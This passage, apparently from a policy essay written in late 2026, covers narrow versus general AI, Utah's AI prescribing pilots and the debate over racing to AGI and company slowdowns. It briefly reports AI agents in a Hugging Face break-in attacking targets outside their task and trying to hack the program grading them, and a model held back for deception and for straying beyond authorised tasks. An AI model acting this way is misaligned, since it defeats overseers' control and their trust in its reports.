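These experiments show that a model trained further on one task keeps its other abilities, and that the new training can change how it uses them. The training examples were deliberately harmful, so the experiments do not show that ordinary specialisation makes models malicious. A program that learned only from chest X-rays, and can only output the probability of pneumonia, has no other abilities to change. This difference is easy to miss when a company calls both kinds of system "medical AI".

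### When the speciality is the danger

Even a system that stays within its field can be dangerous if the field itself is dangerous. Programmers who fix a security flaw and attackers who exploit it both first have to find it and understand what an intruder could do with it. A model that becomes better at finding flaws therefore helps both, and its developer cannot remove the ability to help attackers without losing much of the ability to help programmers. Who benefits more depends on things outside the model, such as whether defenders get it first and how quickly organisations install fixes.

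Biology and chemistry have the same problem. A system that can predict which molecules will poison a patient helps drug designers avoid them. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had changed their drug-design software to favour toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and turning a design into a weapon takes materials and skill that software doesn't provide. But the program was about as domain-specific as AI can be. It could not hold a conversation or pursue a goal of its own, and the danger came entirely from people changing what it was used for.

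Limiting an AI system to a single domain makes it less likely to cause harm on its own in ways its makers never considered, but does little to prevent people from deliberately misusing what it does well. The risk of misuse is small for a medical system that recommends acne creams and large for one that designs viruses to deliver gene therapy, although both have a specific and beneficial goal.

### Which limits hold: Utah's prescribing pilots

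Utah is testing a different kind of limit, on what an AI may do rather than what it knows. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state's Office of AI Policy can relax a rule for one AI product for a limited, supervised period if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. Under one such agreement, Nolla Health has begun a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

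The system examines photographs of the patient's face and structured medical information, then picks from treatments that people have approved in advance. It can prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how supervision loosens in three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions each day. After that, a doctor checks only a weekly sample.

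Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases, so they may have disagreed with up to 40 in every 1,000. If the weekly samples covered a tenth of prescriptions, doctors would see about four of those 40. That would be enough to notice a sudden rise in errors, but would not help most of the patients affected. The arrangement is reasonable mainly because the worst likely mistake is prescribing the wrong cream. The pilot runs until October 2027, so it cannot yet show whether patients are better off. A law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology asks whether the system also needs federal approval, which Utah cannot waive.

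An earlier Utah pilot allowed more serious medicines. Since January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says doctors were to check its decisions for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. In April, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered that each agreement is a "controlled test" of whether a company can use AI safely. Hooper Lundy noted that the incidents reported by then ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. That is reassuring about the prescriptions doctors had reviewed, but a few months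 of renewals would probably not reveal a rare and serious error.

Limits on permissions have the best support in this record. They work even if the underlying model is general-purpose, and even if its training has gone wrong unnoticed. If separate software restricts an AI to choosing from a list of creams, the AI cannot prescribe an opioid, whatever it has learned. Instructing the model to stay within the list would be much weaker, because the model might ignore the instruction.

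Limits on autonomy also help, but people tend to loosen them as a system performs well. Utah's pilot programmes do so by design, much as Google's engineers did when they let an AI control data-centre cooling. This can be sensible if people decide in advance what evidence each step requires, but it leaves them less able to catch mistakes when the system is making the most decisions.

Limits on training data can keep abilities out of a system altogether, which is why AlphaFold does not raise concerns about hacking. But these limits also make a system less useful, since broad training supplied most of MAI-DxO's accuracy. A stated domain is the weakest of the four limits, because calling a model "medical" does not specify what it can do, what it may access or who has to approve its actions.

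Even strict permissions can fail against a system capable of breaking them, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed. A list of approved creams securely limits a program that can only choose creams, but it may not limit a model that can find flaws in the software enforcing the list. Developers who put such a model inside a narrow product would need to secure it as they would a general-purpose model.

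## 2025 to 2026: the case against racing, and the companies' call to slow down

*Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that a race would be bad even for the country most likely to win it. The paper responds to the usual argument for going fast, which is that a rival will otherwise build AGI first. By September 2026, some of the people running the leading AI companies also wanted to slow down, for somewhat different reasons.

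### What a country has to believe before it races

By racing, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean letting one aim, reaching AGI before anyone else, drive a country's AI policy. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. This policy rests on four assumptions:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
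- The security and prosperity of every other country depend on who gains that advantage.
- At least one rival is racing, or probably will.

Supporters of racing add that AGI's benefits would be worth having early, and that safety researchers need powerful models to study. They also expect AI to speed up AI research, which could turn a small lead into a huge one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score the possible outcomes for one country, then revise the scores as their argument proceeds.

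| Outcome | Supporters' view | After adding the risks | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision reflects five ways in which advanced AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm. AI could escape control, or people could misuse AI that obeys them. A country could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. Many smaller shocks could together bring down institutions, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions that they lose control. Alignment research deals directly with only the first. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23 per cent, and solving alignment would reduce that to about 19 per cent.

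A race could also make nuclear war more likely. If AI helped one country find another's missile submarines, the second country might fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and prepare to fire sooner. A race also leaves less time to negotiate a way out of such a crisis.

Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that reveals a dangerous model helps only if somebody can stop. And if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

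### Whether the prize is real, and whether restraint works

The second revision is that being one step ahead may not be enough for a decisive advantage over a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a much larger lead would be hard to keep. Spies can steal a model, competitors can train their own systems on its answers, and a frightened government may sabotage or even bomb a data centre. An AI that rapidly improved itself could produce a larger lead, but it would also be harder to control, and a country that lost control of its AI would gain nothing from its lead.

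This leaves a gap in the argument. In the last column of the table, a country gains nothing by racing alone, but it still does better to race if its rival does (1 instead of 0). A government unsure whether its rival will race would therefore race, unless holding back makes the rival less likely to do so.

Let q be the chance that the rival races if this country races, and r the chance that it races if this country holds back. Racing is then worth 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q, and holding back is worth 3(1 − r). Holding back is better when

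r < 2q/3.

If a rival is 90 per cent likely to answer a race with a race, restraint is the better choice only if it brings that below 60 per cent. The scores are meant only to rank the outcomes, so the two-thirds threshold is not an estimate. But the calculation shows that doubts about the prize do not settle whether to race, and that much depends on how far one country's restraint affects another's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the effect is considerable, since racing gives a rival a reason to race too. They also raise the possibility that a race ending in human extinction would be worse than domination by a rival. In that case, racing might be a mistake even against a rival certain to race.

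Some people accept these dangers and still want a lead, because a country that is well ahead has time to stop and test a model. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, summarises policy ideas for managing AI that automates AI research, including extending America's lead to gain time. In the 2013 race model, a wider gap also lets the leader be safer. The argument works fairly well for measures such as restricting chip exports, which can widen the gap without speeding anyone up. It works less well for faster development at home, which uses up the time the lead was supposed to provide, and not at all if the rival can steal the result.

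One alternative to racing is deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could slow development for a while, but that better software and chips would eventually let developers do without large, vulnerable data centres. A mistaken attack could also start a war. They prefer agreements that each side can verify and enforce, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War. They do not estimate how likely such an agreement is, which a sceptical government would want to know.

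### What China is pursuing

The paper says there was no race to AGI between countries in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were giving away many strong models. It cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned about race language in 2018 and found in 2025 that neither China's public statements nor its known investments suggested a race to AGI.

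China's published policy mostly concerns the wide use of AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published that August, set a target for AI agents, smart devices and similar products to reach adoption rates of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government.

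Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model alarmed American investors in January 2025, says AGI is its goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said later that year that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. His company was then spending at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. The government could back these companies later, and a secret project would not appear in a public plan. American limits on chip exports may also explain part of China's interest in applications, because a country short of chips has reason to get more out of existing models.

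The evidence supports the claims that China competes hard in AI and that some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI. It gives much less support to the claim that the Chinese state has built its policy around reaching AGI first, an assumption on which the argument for an American race depends.

### What the public said it wanted

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people later signed the statement.

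In a preamble, the institute welcomed AI tools that could improve health and prosperity and contrasted them with superintelligence, which it described as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Under that definition, a superhuman system for designing drugs would be legal, but so would a system that excelled only at hacking and AI research, which might be more dangerous than one that was good at everything except those two.

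Polls from the same year are often quoted in support of slowing down, but the choices they offered matter.

| American poll, 2025 | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Pew Research Center, June | Whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in particular tasks | At least a small role: 74% for weather forecasting, 66% for developing medicines |
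| Future of Life Institute, autumn | Several positions on superhuman AI | 64% wanted none "until it is proven safe and controllable", or none ever; 5% favoured fast development with little regulation |

Gallup's question paired faster development with weaker rules, so its result doesn't show how people feel about speed when the rules stay in place. In the same survey, about four in five respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the issue, and its 64 per cent combines people who want a conditional ban with people who want a permanent one. Pew's respondents welcomed some specific uses, but a general-purpose model could serve them too. Americans evidently preferred caution to haste, but they weren't asked to choose between general AI and systems built for one purpose.

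### September 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, a week after a similar statement from Anthropic, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories did not say when anyone should use these tools to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no laboratory could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

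The break-in at Hugging Face that July made the danger less hypothetical. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes OpenAI's agents attacking targets unrelated to their task, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). On September 3 the company released GPT-6 Astra and welcomed people to the AGI era.

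Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay about the dangers of what his company was building. He recalled a night in 2023 when early results convinced him he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He now expected AI to increasingly drive its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards.

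OpenAI published figures on its own acceleration the same day. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day its people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day. The figures support Pachocki's warning but also show that his own department was helping to bring about what he feared.

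On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He told The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon had apparently worked at Anthropic for only a few months, and Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*, reasonably asked for harder evidence of what he had seen. Hubinger's statement is more informative because he had less to gain from embarrassing his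 employer.

In his September 12 essay, Amodei wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thought researchers could learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two to do so could greatly reduce the risk. This weakens one argument for racing, because researchers who already have powerful models to study need time more than they need stronger models.

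He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so they could check its training as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Within two days, other company leaders backed the call for a slowdown, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

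### What became of the pact

Sam Altman had hinted at a safety pact between the laboratories, but competition law was an obstacle. If companies agree to improve their products more slowly, customers may get less for their money, which the law is partly meant to prevent. Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for one. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The companies had not announced any joint limit on their pace when the suit was filed.

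OpenAI then decided on its own to hold back a model. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

The next day, Trump hosted technology leaders at the White House, where six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism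 and police yourselves".

Audits could make a later agreement on pace possible, because no company will slow down for long unless it can check that the others have. Amodei treats outside evaluators as a first step for much the same reason, and he has said that the accord recommends similar measures across the industry. But the accord does not tell anyone to slow down, and as of early December the laboratories did not appear to have made a separate pact to limit their pace. The companies still lack a shared version of the commitment that OpenAI made on its own in its 2018 charter.

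### Would China pause?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a slowdown on the day Coxon resigned. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. He may be right that China would not pause if America paused alone. But his reply doesn't address the international effort the employees had petitioned for, or Amodei's proposal to slow down without giving up America's lead.

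Bessent also treats China's choice as fixed, the assumption that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find least plausible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that the White House took steps during a Chinese state visit that same September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much weaker than a limit on training, but it suggests that the two governments can cooperate on AI safety while competing. Amodei would combine such talks with export controls, so that slower American development did not give China the lead.

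### Whether slowing suits the companies

Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argued that the slowdown served the companies' commercial interests, since spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. If every leading company slowed down, each could spend less on training and sell its existing models for longer. The subscribers' lawsuit relies on a similar idea.

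This explains why a company might want a joint slowdown, but it is a weaker explanation of why one would slow down alone. Anthropic went public in November, and on November 30 Amodei announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It had used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Such a delay risks losing customers to OpenAI, but investors did not seem alarmed, and the shares were up about 8 per cent that morning. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Albergotti's view that caution can be good for business.

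### Whether the companies are serious

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times pointed out that he himself had recommended 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85.

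The wait probably delays research by even less than 14 days at present, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model lets them work 1.6 times as fast as they would unaided, and the new one twice as fast. In 14 days with the old model, they would do 22.4 days' worth of unaided work instead of 28, and they could make up the difference in under three days with the new model. If the new model instead made research ten times as fast as the old one does, the wait would delay research by almost 13 days. The rule therefore has the most effect when self-improvement is fastest, which is when Amodei most wants development slowed. Even then, over the six further generations of models that Häggström assumes, the rule could add no more than 84 days to development. Waits of 60 to 90 days could add about 12 to 18 months.

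Other critics looked at the companies' political conduct. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Amodei has at least taken some positions that would go against his company's interests. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter ones, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) notes both positions with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

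The November releases suggest that the industry had not yet slowed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, Fable scored 174, five points more than GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a gain of five in little more than two months is nearly twice the usual rate. A single gain is weak evidence of a trend, and both companies had presumably done much of the training before September, so the scores could not yet reflect Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is the best evidence that safety tests can stop a release, but the company was selling a stronger model within two months.

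Amodei and Pachocki both say that their companies need outside rules, but Congress has not passed any. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, counted three major proposals in early December. Representative Lori Trahan's bill would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so it would control release more than development. The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, comes closest to what the companies requested because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's March 2028 target for having an automated AI researcher.

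### Slower, or somewhere else

The companies have not rejected the idea that they are in a race. Pachocki called racing forward at all costs absurd, but that rules out only the most reckless kind of race. Amodei still thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that stopping is infeasible and undesirable. In describing Anthropic's sacrifice, he wrote that a "six-week delay is very substantial in a race" in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

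Amodei prefers to speak of a "race to the top", in which a careful company attracts staff and customers and its rivals copy its precautions. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its practices and tell the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in that practice. The early race models left out this advantage of competition. But Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that rivals then copy Anthropic's pace as well as its precautions.

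The companies mainly want to change one claim in the race framing, that rivals will not stop. They still aim to build far more capable general AI, a goal the Future of Life Institute's statement rejects. Coxon rejected the race itself, at least for himself, when he resigned.

Choosing a specific goal changes what a company builds, but not necessarily how fast. A company could hurry towards better cancer drugs, or approach AGI slowly. Pachocki is unusually frank about this choice in his essay, writing that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics with more effort but gave priority to self-improvement and to automating alignment research, which he considered more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage in *An Alien Mind*, a commentary named after the essay, and says he would prefer AI to be better at medical research and worse at improving itself. Yet two days after Pachocki's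 essay, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A company can evidently make historic progress in mathematics without specialising in it, which makes it harder to persuade the people who run such companies to specialise.

After watching Apple introduce a folding phone that week, Shultz wrote that he was pining for technology whose makers could easily explain what it did. A slower race to AGI would not give him that, but one of the ideas listed by Import AI might, because it would move computing power and talent from automating AI research to new applications and wider use of existing models.

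Anthropic's waiting period applies the same idea on a very small scale. For 14 days, the company may sell a new model or use it to search for drugs or write software for hospitals, but may not use it to make the next model more capable. The rule treats that one use of a general-purpose model as more dangerous than the rest, though it does not specify what Anthropic should build.
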